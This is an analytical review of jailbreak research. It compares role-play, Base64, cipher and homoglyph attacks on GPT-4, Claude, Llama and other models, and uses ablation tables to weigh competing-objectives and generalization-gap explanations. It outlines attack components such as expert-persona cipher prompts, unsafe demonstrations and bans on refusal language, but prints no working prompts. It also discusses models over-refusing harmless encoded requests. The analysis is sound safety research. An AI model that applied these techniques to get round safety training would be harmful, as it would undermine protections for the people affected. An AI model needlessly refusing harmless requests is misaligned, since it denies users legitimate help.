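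The 0.61 estimate assumes that the parts succeed independently, but they probably succeeded on many of the same requests, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The true share that at least one part could unlock is therefore probably lower. If each part instead added a fixed amount to the log-odds of a harmful answer, as in the toy model, GPT-4's separate rates would predict a combined rate of about 0.98, though this figure is rough because the starting rate comes from a single harmful answer. The observed 0.56 is about what one should expect if the parts succeed on overlapping requests, but surprisingly low if their effects add in log-odds.

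Neither benchmark accounts for whether a model can read the encoding. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, each of the two format rules alone succeeded on 0.28 of requests, and the independence formula predicts about 0.50 for the combination. The actual rate was zero because the model could not read Base64, and every reply was unclear.

More elaborate combinations, with further rules on style and content, did even better. The most successful one on GPT-4 reached 0.94 on that model and 0.81 on Claude with the 32 requests, and 0.93 and 0.87 with the 317 held-out requests. The results on the larger set confirm that these methods worked broadly, but they also show how much a rate based on 32 requests can change, as another combination rose from 0.69 to 0.86 on GPT-4. The researchers tested none of that combination's parts separately on the larger set, so this experiment can't show which of them made it effective.

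### Role-play and Base64 on different models

The three models had quite different weaknesses. The next table lists success rates for several kinds of method and the explanation Wei and colleagues discussed each under. For role-play, it gives the range across four prompts they took from a public jailbreak site.

| Kind of method | Filed under | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
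| Role-play | Competing objectives | 0.00–0.75 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.66–0.97 |
| Agreeable opening | Competing objectives | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Ban on refusal language | Competing objectives | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Short, simple words only | Competing objectives | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Base64 request and reply | Generalization gap | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Unrelated tasks around the request | Generalization gap | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
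| Encyclopedia-style article | Generalization gap | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Role-play almost always failed on Claude v1.3, while Base64 worked on more than a third of requests. But on GPT-3.5 Turbo, all four role-play prompts worked on most requests, and Base64 hardly ever worked.

The paper's text misstates two of its results for Claude. It gives every role-play method a success rate of zero, but the results list one variant at 0.09, or three requests. It also says that Claude refused the harmless control question under role-play. In the detailed results, Claude failed the control under two of the four role-play prompts and answered it correctly under the other two. Anthropic's training against harmful role-play had therefore not simply taught the model to reject any prompt that assigned it a role. In at least two cases Claude seems to have distinguished a harmless request from harmful ones,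 although a single control question is weak evidence.

GPT-3.5's results are weak evidence about safety training, because the model could not read Base64 and failed even the harmless control. The protection that came from this inability would not last as models became more capable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to harmless biology questions and measured how much accuracy each model lost. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Decoding ability explains part of the difference, as Claude Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

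Zhu and colleagues measured models' ability, not whether they refuse, so their results do not show that newer models answer harmful requests in cipher. They also report that most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's production classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and replies. The 2023 experiment's analysis includes no comparable screening, so its success rates should not be applied to current products.

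The contrast between role-play and Base64 rules out the crudest single-cause account, in which jailbreaks differ only in strength and models only in general robustness. If that account were right, the more robust model would do at least as well as the other against every method. Claude did far better than GPT-4 against the strongest role-play prompt (0.00 versus 0.75), about the same against Base64, and worse against the simplest combination (0.66 versus 0.56).

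A single-cause account can still explain the contrast if it holds that only the coverage of refusal training matters, provided the model can read the request. Claude's training covered role-play but not exchanges in Base64, and GPT-3.5 could not read Base64 at all. It would therefore be a mistake to treat role-play as the pure case of competing objectives and Base64 as the pure case of a generalization gap, and to read the contrast as proof that both exist. In the table, each category also contains a method that succeeded on at least a quarter of requests to Claude and another that never succeeded, so the two labels do not separate the methods that worked from those that did not.

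The Base64 ablations are stronger evidence against a single cause than the contrast between models is. When the prompt already required a Base64 reply, encoding the request raised harmful answers from two to 11 on GPT-4 and from one to 12 on Claude. The pressure of the format rule alone does not explain that increase. When the request was already encoded, adding the rule raised harmful answers from three to 11 on GPT-4 and from none to 12 on Claude, which an unfamiliar request alone does not explain either. The coverage account can be extended to include unfamiliar replies, but it then has to allow that a format instruction decides whether the model's existing refusal training takes effect, which is close to a mixed explanation. None of the 30 methods combined a role with a cipher, as expert-persona cipher prompts do, so the experiment does not show how those two would interact.

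### Reading a cause from a successful combination

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026) takes the success of combined methods as evidence of a generalization gap and argues that no training set could cover all the possible combinations.

The study tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with a comparative layout, an authoritative role and a request that the model rate its own answer. None of these is an encoding. It used 70 requests in seven categories of harm, and reports the ablation as the number of categories in which each version succeeded:

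| Parts of the prompt | Categories with a success |
|---|---|
| Layout alone | 1 of 7 |
| Layout and role | 2 of 7 |
| Role and self-rating | 3 of 7 |
| Layout and self-rating | 5 of 7 |
| All three | 5 of 7 |

The table does not establish that the parts fail separately, because it tests only one of them alone. The self-rating request appears in all three of the most successful versions and might have succeeded in five categories by itself, in which case there would be no combined effect to explain. Adding the role to the best pair did not change the result. With only seven categories, the rise from one success to five has a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, if one treats the categories as independent trials. The study does not report how it combined the results of ten requests into a single success or failure for each category.

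Even if the effect is real, the study does not establish why it occurs. It proposes that several demanding tasks at once overload the model's reasoning, leaving too little for the safety judgment. This is a different hypothesis from a generalization gap, because overload could cause failures even on combinations that were common in training, and a model with plenty of spare capacity could still fail on an unfamiliar one. The study measured neither load nor familiarity. It also gives educational framing as an example of competing objectives, yet describes its own comparative layout as harmful content in an educational disguise. By its own definitions, at least part of the combined prompt is therefore a case of competing objectives, which the study does not credit as an explanation.

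A much larger experiment shows that combinations can be powerful without any encoding. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a closing set of task and reply instructions. They tested all eight ways of including or leaving out these parts, which is the design that the April study lacked. The harmful requests stayed in plain English throughout. These are the average rates of harmful compliance for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, across 457 requests and four versions of the role-play:

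| Parts included | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Instructions | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% |
| All three | 80.2% |

Each part alone added between 3.7 and 12.5 percentage points, and all three together added 66.3. The three single-part rates sum to 63.4%, so by the same counting argument, at least 17% of cases led to harmful compliance with the complete prompt but not with any single part. The finding depends on the judge's labels, and the judge marked about 16% of its decisions in the wider four-model data as uncertain. In a worst-case relabeling, adding either the scenario or the instructions to the other would still increase compliance, but the extra effect of having both could disappear.

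Chowdhury and colleagues also measured the models' activations. Where role-play had overturned a refusal, the difference in activations between harmful and matched harmless requests remained strong at the request but faded just before the reply began. The persistence at the request is partly unavoidable, since instructions that come after a request cannot change how the model processed the request's words. Even so, a combination can evidently succeed while the model still represents the request as different from a harmless one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that combinations work by making harm unrecognizable.

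This does not show that competing objectives caused the failures, because the complete role-play prompts may also have been less familiar than their parts. A high success rate is not enough to support the April study's conclusion either, and researchers would have to vary familiarity directly. They could train a model to refuse requests that use some combinations of these parts, then test it on other combinations. If it refused only in the combinations it had trained on, that would be evidence of a generalization gap.

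## Removing the expert role from cipher prompts

Wei and colleagues never put a role and a cipher in the same prompt. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) tested expert-persona cipher prompts, which cast the model as an expert in a cipher and tell it to converse in that cipher, and then removed parts of them to see which mattered. In one condition, the prompt claimed that a cipher was in use when none was, and GPT-4 gave about as many unsafe replies as it did with real ciphers. The study, formally published in 2024, tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so its figures are out of date, but the pattern in them still bears directly on the dispute.

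### What the study measured

In the full prompt, instructions gave the model its role, told it to communicate in the cipher instead of just translating, and explained how the cipher worked. Three demonstrations followed, each pairing a question from the same category of harm as the request with an unsafe answer that human annotators wrote. The researchers enciphered the demonstrations and the request, and a program decoded the replies.

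The requests came from a Chinese safety benchmark, 199 in each of 11 domains, and the researchers also translated them into English. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was unsafe. In the crimes domain, human annotators checked samples of 50 replies, and GPT-4's judgments matched theirs 96.3% of the time on average. The figures in the component-removal experiments match those for the crimes domain, so the evidence about the parts of the prompt comes from 199 requests, not all 2,189.

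Many of the questions in this study were harmless, so an "unsafe reply" is not quite a successful attack in the usual sense. One question in the physical-harm domain was whether long phone use damages eyesight. GPT-4 normally answered it politely, but under the no-cipher prompt it replied with sarcastic abuse. Unsafe rates of nearly 100% in domains such as insults and mental health therefore partly reflect a change of tone prompted by the demonstrations. The crimes domain is closer to an ordinary jailbreak test, but even there GPT-4 could answer some questions safely without refusing. For example, when asked whether people can trade counterfeit money online, it explained that this is illegal.

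Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the models could hold a conversation in each cipher. Two annotators read 50 replies per cipher and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant to the question. With English requests, GPT-4's replies were valid 100% of the time in ASCII codes (numbers that stand for characters), 94% in a Caesar cipher and 86% in Morse code. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were valid 48% of the time in ASCII and never in the other two. The unsafe rates include invalid replies in the denominator, so a model that misread many requests would look safer than it was.

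### A cipher prompt with no cipher

In the no-cipher condition, the request, the demonstrations and the replies were all in ordinary language. The instruction block called the model an expert in an unspecified cipher, and a second reminder to use the cipher took the place of the explanation. These are the percentages of unsafe replies with each part present or absent:

| Model and language | Neither part | Demonstrations only | Instruction block only | Both |
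|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4, Chinese | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, English | 0 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 38.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chinese | 0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 35.7 |

The usual measure of interaction is the combined rate minus the two separate rates, plus the rate with neither part. For GPT-4 in English it is

70.9 − 3.0 − 1.0 + 0 = 66.9 percentage points

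The corresponding figures are 48.3 for GPT-4 in Chinese, and 22.1 in English and 23.7 in Chinese for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the 199 English requests, GPT-4 gave 141 unsafe replies with both parts, six with the block alone and two with the demonstrations alone. At least 133 requests therefore got an unsafe reply only when the prompt had both parts.

The data do not establish that the block and the demonstrations interact, because two effects that add in log-odds can also produce a sudden jump, as in the toy model. If GPT-4's true rate of unsafe replies with neither part were about one in 7,700, adding the two effects in log-odds would give 70.9%. Zero unsafe replies out of 199 cannot rule out a rate that low.

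The result rules out the simplest form of the generalization gap as a full explanation. GPT-4 had nothing to decode, and the requests were in plain English, the kind of text that refusal training covers best. It handled all 199 requests safely when they came without the framing. Framing can therefore produce unsafe replies on a large scale without any unfamiliar characters, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts. But the result doesn't show how much an encoding adds to the effect when one is used.

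The comparison between the two models also fits the competing-objectives explanation. In English, GPT-4 resisted each part alone better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but gave nearly twice as many unsafe replies when both were present. Yuan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's higher unsafe rates to its being better at understanding and following cipher instructions. English prompts require no decoding, so GPT-4 may have been better at following the framing.

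Results from other models complicate this account. In a smaller test of the same no-cipher prompt, Falcon-Chat, an open model with 180 billion parameters, gave unsafe replies 70% of the time, but Claude 2 did so only 6% of the time and OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 only 2%. Among Meta's Llama 2 chat models, the rates were 16% for the smallest, 24% for the middle one and 0% for the largest, perhaps because the largest ran with an additional safety prompt. All of these models gave valid replies at least 80% of the time, so the ability to follow instructions can't be the only thing that matters. Differences in safety training are an obvious possible explanation for the remaining variation.

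### How real ciphers change the result

Yuan and colleagues removed the same parts from prompts that contained real ciphers. The table gives GPT-4's unsafe rates in percent. For Chinese, the study used UTF and Unicode, which are ways of writing characters as codes. A dash means GPT-4 produced hardly any valid replies.

| Cipher | Full prompt | No instruction block | No demonstrations | Safe demonstrations |
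|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (English) | 70.9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Caesar | 73.4 | 52.8 | – | 25.6 |
| ASCII | 68.3 | 57.8 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Morse | 55.3 | 60.8 | – | 39.7 |
| None (Chinese) | 53.3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| UTF (Chinese) | 46.2 | 2.5 | 15.7 | 1.5 |
| Unicode (Chinese) | 10.7 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 1.0 |

With the three English ciphers, more than half of GPT-4's replies were still unsafe after the researchers removed the role, the explicit format rule and the explanation. Unsafe replies fell sharply for Caesar and modestly for ASCII. They rose by 11 requests for Morse, which sampling error could explain. With plain English, removing the same text cut unsafe replies to 1.0%.

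The second column of figures contains the study's best evidence that encoding matters. In each English row, the prompt consists of unsafe demonstrations and a request, with no instruction block. Putting them in a cipher raised unsafe replies from 1.0% to between 52.8% and 60.8%, as one would expect if refusal training generalized poorly to encoded text. But the comparison is flawed because encoded demonstrations also give the model examples of replies in the cipher, which imply a format rule even when the prompt doesn't state one. As in Wei and colleagues' Base64 experiment, an encoded request worked together with pressure to give an encoded reply.

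A real cipher and the claim of one seem to act largely as substitutes. Given unsafe demonstrations, the claim alone produced unsafe replies to 70.9% of requests, the Caesar cipher without the block produced them for 52.8%, and the two together for 73.4%. If the two effects had added in log-odds, the combined figure would have been above 99%.

One explanation is that the cipher and the expert role exploit the same weakness. Each leads the model to treat the conversation as something other than ordinary language, so combining them adds little. Another is that the rate of unsafe answers has a ceiling. If a quarter of the crimes questions seldom draw an unsafe answer even from a model without refusal training, no prompt could push the rate much above 75%. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how many of the questions such a model would answer unsafely, so their figures can't distinguish between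 these explanations.

Chinese encodings show the opposite pattern on GPT-4, where removing the instruction block cut unsafe replies from 46.2% to 2.5% in UTF and from 10.7% to zero in Unicode. Perhaps GPT-4 needed the instructions to converse in these encodings at all, but the study gives no validity rates for the versions without the block. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same removal made little difference (39.2% to 36.7% in UTF, 26.6% to 29.2% in Unicode). Yuan and colleagues write that the instruction block matters in most cases and especially when there is no cipher. The claim about prompts without a cipher is well supported, but for real ciphers the block's importance varied so much with the language and the model that an average would mean little.

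### What the demonstrations contribute

Removing the demonstrations took away both help with the cipher and a pattern of unsafe answers to imitate. GPT-4 could then no longer hold a conversation in Caesar or Morse, so those conditions don't measure refusal.

Yuan and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by replacing the unsafe demonstrations with safe ones, harmless questions with harmless answers, in the same cipher. GPT-4 could then communicate again but had no unsafe example to imitate. Its rate of unsafe replies fell from 70.9% with the full prompt to 1.0% in plain English, and from 68.3% to 2.0% in ASCII, so the unsafe tone of the examples was essential for these prompts.

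With Caesar and Morse, by contrast, GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies to 25.6% and 39.7% of requests, respectively, although every example it had seen was harmless. A model that merely imitated its examples would not have done this. The instruction block was still present, but the same kind of block around plain English produced only 1.0% unsafe replies, so the ciphers themselves seem to have weakened GPT-4's safety behavior. This is good evidence of a generalization gap for those two ciphers, but not for ASCII, which GPT-4 handled at least as well. The study does not explain this difference. The figures also don't show how often GPT-4 refused, misread or safely answered the remaining requests.

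In Chinese UTF, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe replies more often with safe demonstrations (43.7% of requests) than with unsafe ones (39.2%). The human check found the judge less reliable in that setting, at 88.5%, so the small difference is weak evidence that safe demonstrations work better. But an unsafe tone clearly wasn't necessary to get unsafe replies there.

In the no-cipher condition in English, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe replies to 12.6% of requests with the block alone and to 2.5% after the researchers added safe demonstrations. The safe demonstrations seem to have pushed the model toward safe answers, so comparing them with unsafe demonstrations may exaggerate how much the unsafe ones add.

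The study did not test an encoded request with safe demonstrations and no instruction block, which would have been particularly useful because it would have let GPT-4 learn the cipher with very little framing. If the rate of unsafe replies in Caesar had stayed near 25%, the case for a generalization gap would be much stronger. If it had fallen to almost zero, the role and the format rule would look necessary.

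### Naming English instead of a cipher

Yuan and colleagues then replaced the name of the supposed cipher in the no-cipher prompt with "English" for English requests and "Chinese" for Chinese ones. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the expert role, the rule about which language to use, and the unsafe demonstrations. On GPT-4, unsafe replies fell from 70.9% to 1.0% in English and from 53.3% to 9.6% in Chinese.

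Expertise alone therefore does not explain the effect. In English, an expert role with the wrong subject was no more effective than no instruction block. In Chinese, the 9.6% rate was well above the 0.5% with the demonstrations alone (19 requests against one), so the rest of the block had some influence even without mentioning a cipher.

Both sides can cite this result as support. Yuan and colleagues favor a generalization gap. They suggest that safety training takes place mainly in natural language, so telling a model to communicate in something else can bypass it. On their account, the unfamiliarity lies more in the kind of conversation the model takes itself to be having than in the characters themselves. They present the study as confirming and extending Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization.

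They also propose that the prompt activates a "secret cipher" inside the model. As evidence, they report that GPT-4, given the no-cipher prompt, exchanged strings of scrambled letters, digits or symbols with the user, though it normally declined to respond to such strings. But they do not show that the strings meant anything, and a model can produce text that looks like a cipher without encoding anything. In the main experiment GPT-4 answered in readable English, so a hidden code is not needed to explain the unsafe rates.

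They also tried other names on a harmful question. GPT-4 complied when the prompt used an invented word or described the language as fake, and refused when it described the language as human. These results fit their account, but they come from one question, with one reply for each name.

A defender of competing objectives would note that the request was in ordinary English throughout and only the instruction changed. A rule to speak in a cipher seems to conflict with an ordinary refusal, at least if the model gives the rule enough weight. A refusal in English fully obeys a rule to speak English, so replacing the cipher with English would remove the conflict with safety training.

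This argument also has a gap, because the format rule alone gives no reason to prefer a harmful answer to a refusal. In the no-cipher condition, GPT-4's harmful answers were in plain English, so they followed the cipher rule no better than a plain English refusal would have. If the model could treat a plain English answer as being in the cipher, it could have treated a refusal the same way.

The demonstrations might supply that reason. GPT-4 was told to use a cipher that the prompt never defined, so it could only work out what the cipher was from the demonstrations. It may have inferred that speaking in the cipher meant answering as the assistant in the demonstrations did. This would explain why the block and the demonstrations each did so little alone, since the block left the cipher undefined and the demonstrations came with no instruction to treat them as a code. It would also explain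 why safe demonstrations and the word "English" each stopped the effect. If so, the failure would count as competing objectives, because the model would be following an instruction whose content came from the demonstrations.

One of the paper's examples slightly supports the idea. Under the no-cipher prompt, GPT-4 completed 99 of 100 harmless tasks correctly. In the one listed failure, it had to say whether a remark about an easy test was positive, negative or neutral, but it interpreted the remark as a coded message that a mission had gone smoothly. The model therefore treated plain English as a code at least once. Researchers could test the hypothesis without harmful material by giving the model examples in an unusual style, such as answers in rhyme. If the model rhymed more when the prompt named an undefined cipher than when it named English, it would be using the examples to define the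 cipher.

None of the conditions removed the expert role alone. One row label in the paper's tables suggests otherwise, but the label refers to the whole instruction block, including the format rule and, for real ciphers, the explanation. Substituting English comes closer to testing the role, but it changed both the subject of the expertise and the language of the reply rule. Testing one prompt with the cipher rule but no expert role, and another with the role but no rule, would show which of the two GPT-4 was responding to. The published results show that a claim about a cipher made a very large difference and that the word "expert" was not enough, but they don't show whether the role added anything to the claim.

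### Reruns on newer models

Cipher prompts are still used in safety testing. Zhu and colleagues drew their 28 jailbreaks from a bug bounty program, government red-teamers and published papers, including Yuan and colleagues' study. But later experiments have mostly rerun complete prompts without testing their components separately.

Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Paradox*, tested a version of the 2023 prompt as a baseline on 520 harmful requests. Their results table labels it with Yuan and colleagues' name for the no-cipher condition, but they describe using a real Caesar cipher, with the instruction block and unsafe demonstrations, so the test does not replicate the no-cipher result. The prompt never succeeded on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded on 0.2% of requests to GPT-5 and 6.7% to GPT-5 Chat, which answers without extended reasoning. It succeeded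 far more often on two open-weight Chinese models, Qwen3-235B (43.3%) and DeepSeek V3.2 (77.7%).

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, used a test from Yuan and colleagues, pooling four kinds of encoding. On a scale where 100 is safest, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 99.88, GPT-5 mini scored 96.80 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.15. These are the smaller, cheaper versions of each family, listed in the paper as Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. GPT-4o scored 64.85 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.13. Harmless misreadings presumably count as safe.

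GPT-4o gave no harmful answers in one study and failed about a third of the time in the other. The studies used different mixtures of ciphers and different judges, so neither figure should be taken as the model's vulnerability to cipher prompts in general. In both, several newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted these prompts, while some DeepSeek models did not.

It is less clear why the newer models resist. Handa and colleagues found that GPT-4o decoded all 50 harmful requests in Base64 but gave harmful answers to only 10% of them. They take the drop from the rates in the 2023 papers as evidence that safety training now covers common encodings. But their prompts contained no examples of unsafe answers, and in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, removing such examples cut GPT-4's unsafe replies in ASCII from 68.3% to 6.5% with no change in training. Some of the apparent improvement could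 therefore come from weaker framing.

Hoang and colleagues kept the block and the unsafe demonstrations, so that objection does not apply to their low rates. But a model might resist the complete prompt because its refusal training now covers Caesar ciphers, because it has learned to distrust unsafe examples, or because it rejects the expert role. Each would lower the overall rate, so the rate alone cannot distinguish between them. Repeating the four no-cipher conditions on a current model would help, since better coverage of encoded text could not explain a change in those results.

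## Adding harmless requests and unencoded templates as controls

A model that refuses every harmful request in a cipher may recognize the harm, or it may reject anything written in that cipher. Testing only harmful requests can't distinguish these explanations. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and found only one that applied the same transformations to harmless requests and reported how often models rejected them. In that paper, Handa and colleagues reworded 50 harmful requests to make them safe while keeping the alarming vocabulary. Across five ciphers, the highest share wrongly treated as unsafe was 16%, for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A later version of the paper reported up to 40% for gpt-oss-20b. Without plain-text rates for the same reworded requests, it is unclear how many of these errors the ciphers caused.

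In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran the missing comparisons. They sent harmful and harmless requests in plain and encoded form, and added a scaffold condition that put plain text in the encoded prompt's template. On three of the four models they tested, the template alone increased refusals of harmful requests.

### The harm gap and its two parts

The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Tülu-3-8B. Each received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts on the same themes, such as defamation. The encoding replaced 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes (homoglyph substitution). When told to decode such text, the models succeeded on 88% to 98% of requests.

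The template was a single line with a statement that the request was encoded and the name of the scheme. It had no expert role, format rule or demonstrations. The paper says the template also included an instruction for the model to work with the encoding, but the wording in its supplement does not.

The study's main measure is the harm gap:

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

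A gap of 1 means that the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one. A gap of 0 means that it refuses both equally often. The scaffold condition makes it possible to split the loss of this gap under encoding:

total loss = (plain gap − scaffold gap) + (scaffold gap − encoded gap)

The difference between the plain and scaffold conditions is the part of the effect due to the template, and the difference between the scaffold and encoded conditions is the part due to the encoded characters. The table lists refusal rates and harm gaps in the order plain, scaffold, encoded.

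| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap | Template part | Character part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.10 / 0.83 / 0.99 | +0.83 / +0.16 / −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.11 / 0.12 / 0.33 | +0.82 / +0.80 / +0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.96 / 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.16 / 0.46 / 0.50 | +0.80 / +0.52 / +0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
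| Mistral-7B | 0.37 / 0.60 / 0.91 | 0.01 / 0.12 / 0.64 | +0.36 / +0.48 / +0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

The one-line template, without any encoding, removed most of the gap between Llama's refusals of harmful and harmless requests. It raised refusals of harmless requests from 10 to 83 out of 100, and encoding the text raised them to 99. Refusals of harmful requests stayed between 93 and 99 throughout, so a test with only harmful requests would have made Llama look almost perfectly safe.

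Qwen showed the opposite pattern. The template made almost no difference, while the changed characters raised refusals of harmless requests from 12 to 33. The 95% interval is 0.56 to 0.78 for the template part on Llama and 0.11 to 0.39 for the character part on Qwen. The character part on Tülu and the template part on Mistral could each be zero.

In a separate run, the four models' refusal rates on harmful requests were up to 57 percentage points apart in plain text but only 8 points apart with homoglyphs. Four identical models would typically be about 4 points apart by chance on this many requests. On harmless requests, homoglyphs widened the range from 15 points to 69. Zhang and colleagues criticize the usual test because it gives nearly the same score to a model that still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and to one that no longer does. They do not argue that refusing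 all homoglyph text is wrong, since few legitimate users write that way.

### More refusal or less discrimination?

The harm gap can shrink because the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it has become more likely to refuse any request. In the second case, the refusal rate for harmful requests is already near 100% and can barely rise, so the rate for harmless requests catches up. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which happened.

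Log-odds, as in the earlier toy model, allow a rough check. Suppose the template adds the same amount to the log-odds of refusing every request. On Llama, the rise in refusals of harmless requests implies an addition of

ln(0.83 / 0.17) − ln(0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 3.8

Adding 3.8 to Llama's log-odds of refusing harmful requests predicts a refusal rate of about 0.998, and therefore a harm gap of about 0.17, close to the observed 0.16. A general push toward refusal is thus enough to explain the template's effect on Llama, without assuming that Llama became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The same calculation predicts that Tülu would refuse 99% of harmful requests in the scaffold condition, and it refused 98%.

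The characters had a different effect on Qwen. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 92% to 88%, but they should have risen to about 98% if the characters had only made it more ready to refuse. This suggests that Qwen became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in the encoded text. The 98% estimate is approximate because it treats all requests of one kind as equally likely to be refused, but the discrepancy is larger than sampling error would usually produce.

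### What the template means for competing objectives

If the template had put pressure on the models to comply, refusals of harmful requests should have fallen in the scaffold condition. The largest drop was one request, on Qwen. Mistral is the most informative case because it refused only 37% of harmful requests in plain text, which left room for change in either direction. Its refusal rate rose to 60% with the template.

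Some of Mistral's increase in refusals may be an artifact. In the scaffold condition, 38% of its replies repeated the request, and the judge counted replies that only repeated it as refusals. Repeating a request does not answer it, though, so there is still no sign that the template made Mistral more compliant.

This result seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' no-cipher experiment, in which adding framing to plain English made GPT-4 far less safe. But that effect depended on unsafe demonstrations as well as the instruction block, and Zhang and colleagues' template had neither. Their result is evidence against the idea that announcing an encoding is enough to make a model comply, but it doesn't show what roles, format rules and demonstrations do. It also shows that framing can make a model more likely to refuse, so researchers can't assume that removing it from a prompt will make the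 model safer.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces needless refusals to cues that models learn from harmful training examples and that also appear in harmless requests. In its experiments, 248 harmless examples built around those cues gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than about 22,000 general ones. The line's mention of encoding could be such a cue if the developer's safety data included known cipher attacks. Refusal training would then be generalizing too far, the opposite of a generalization gap. Zhang and colleagues did not test this idea, but one could do so by replacing the line with an equally odd but unrelated one, such as a note that someone dictated the request. If Llama then answered most harmless requests again, the mention of encoding would be the likely cause of the refusals.

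The homoglyph results don't fit a simple generalization gap either. All four models could read the encoded text, and they refused between 88% and 98% of the harmful requests written in it. Mistral refused far more harmful requests in homoglyphs than in plain English.

### A second encoding with a different result

Zhang and colleagues tried seven encodings. Only homoglyphs and Unicode's mathematical bold letters passed their checks on more than one model. Llama, Qwen and Tülu decoded the bold letters perfectly. The table omits Mistral, which could not decode the bold letters, and takes the plain-text rates from the separate run. It lists figures in the order plain text, homoglyphs, bold letters.

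| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 / 0.99 / 0.59 | 0.10 / 0.99 / 0.41 | +0.82 / 0.00 / +0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.11 / 0.33 / 0.09 | +0.81 / +0.59 / +0.77 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 / 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.16 / 0.51 / 0.06 | +0.79 / +0.42 / +0.38 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the homoglyph result did not replicate with bold letters. Llama kept a small harm gap, and Qwen kept nearly all of its gap. They conclude that the loss depends on the combination of model and encoding, and decline to generalize about encodings.

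The refusal rates on harmful requests matter more for the dispute over causes. With bold letters, these rates fell by 33 percentage points on Llama and 51 on Tülu, although both models could read every request. A generalization gap predicts this drop, and I think it is the study's best evidence for one. On Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose at the same time, from 10% to 41%. A general change in readiness to refuse would have moved both rates in the same direction, so Llama must have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

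Zhang and colleagues report no scaffold condition for the bold letters, so the template could have contributed to the fall. This seems less likely because the homoglyph template did not make models comply and the three templates in their supplement differ only in the name of the encoding, but the name itself might matter. They also did not measure how often models gave harmful answers when they did not refuse.

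### How refusals changed during training

Comparing different models cannot show which part of training produced a difference, because their data and methods differ too. Tülu 3 allows a better comparison because its developers released the model after each stage of training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used example answers to about 939,000 prompts, roughly 111,000 of them from datasets on safety and on requests the model should decline.
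- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems.

To discourage needless refusals, the developers also included contrastive prompts, which are harmless but resemble prompts the model should refuse. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on the same 200 requests after each stage.

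| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful refused | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain, harmless refused | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain harm gap | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Homoglyphs, harmful refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Homoglyphs, harmless refused | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Homoglyph harm gap | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.46 |

In plain text, nearly all of the improvement came at the DPO stage, as the model refused fewer harmless requests. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a similar result in Hausa. Adding DPO after fine-tuning cut refusals of harmless prompts from 40.5% to 11.0%, while the model still refused every harmful prompt.

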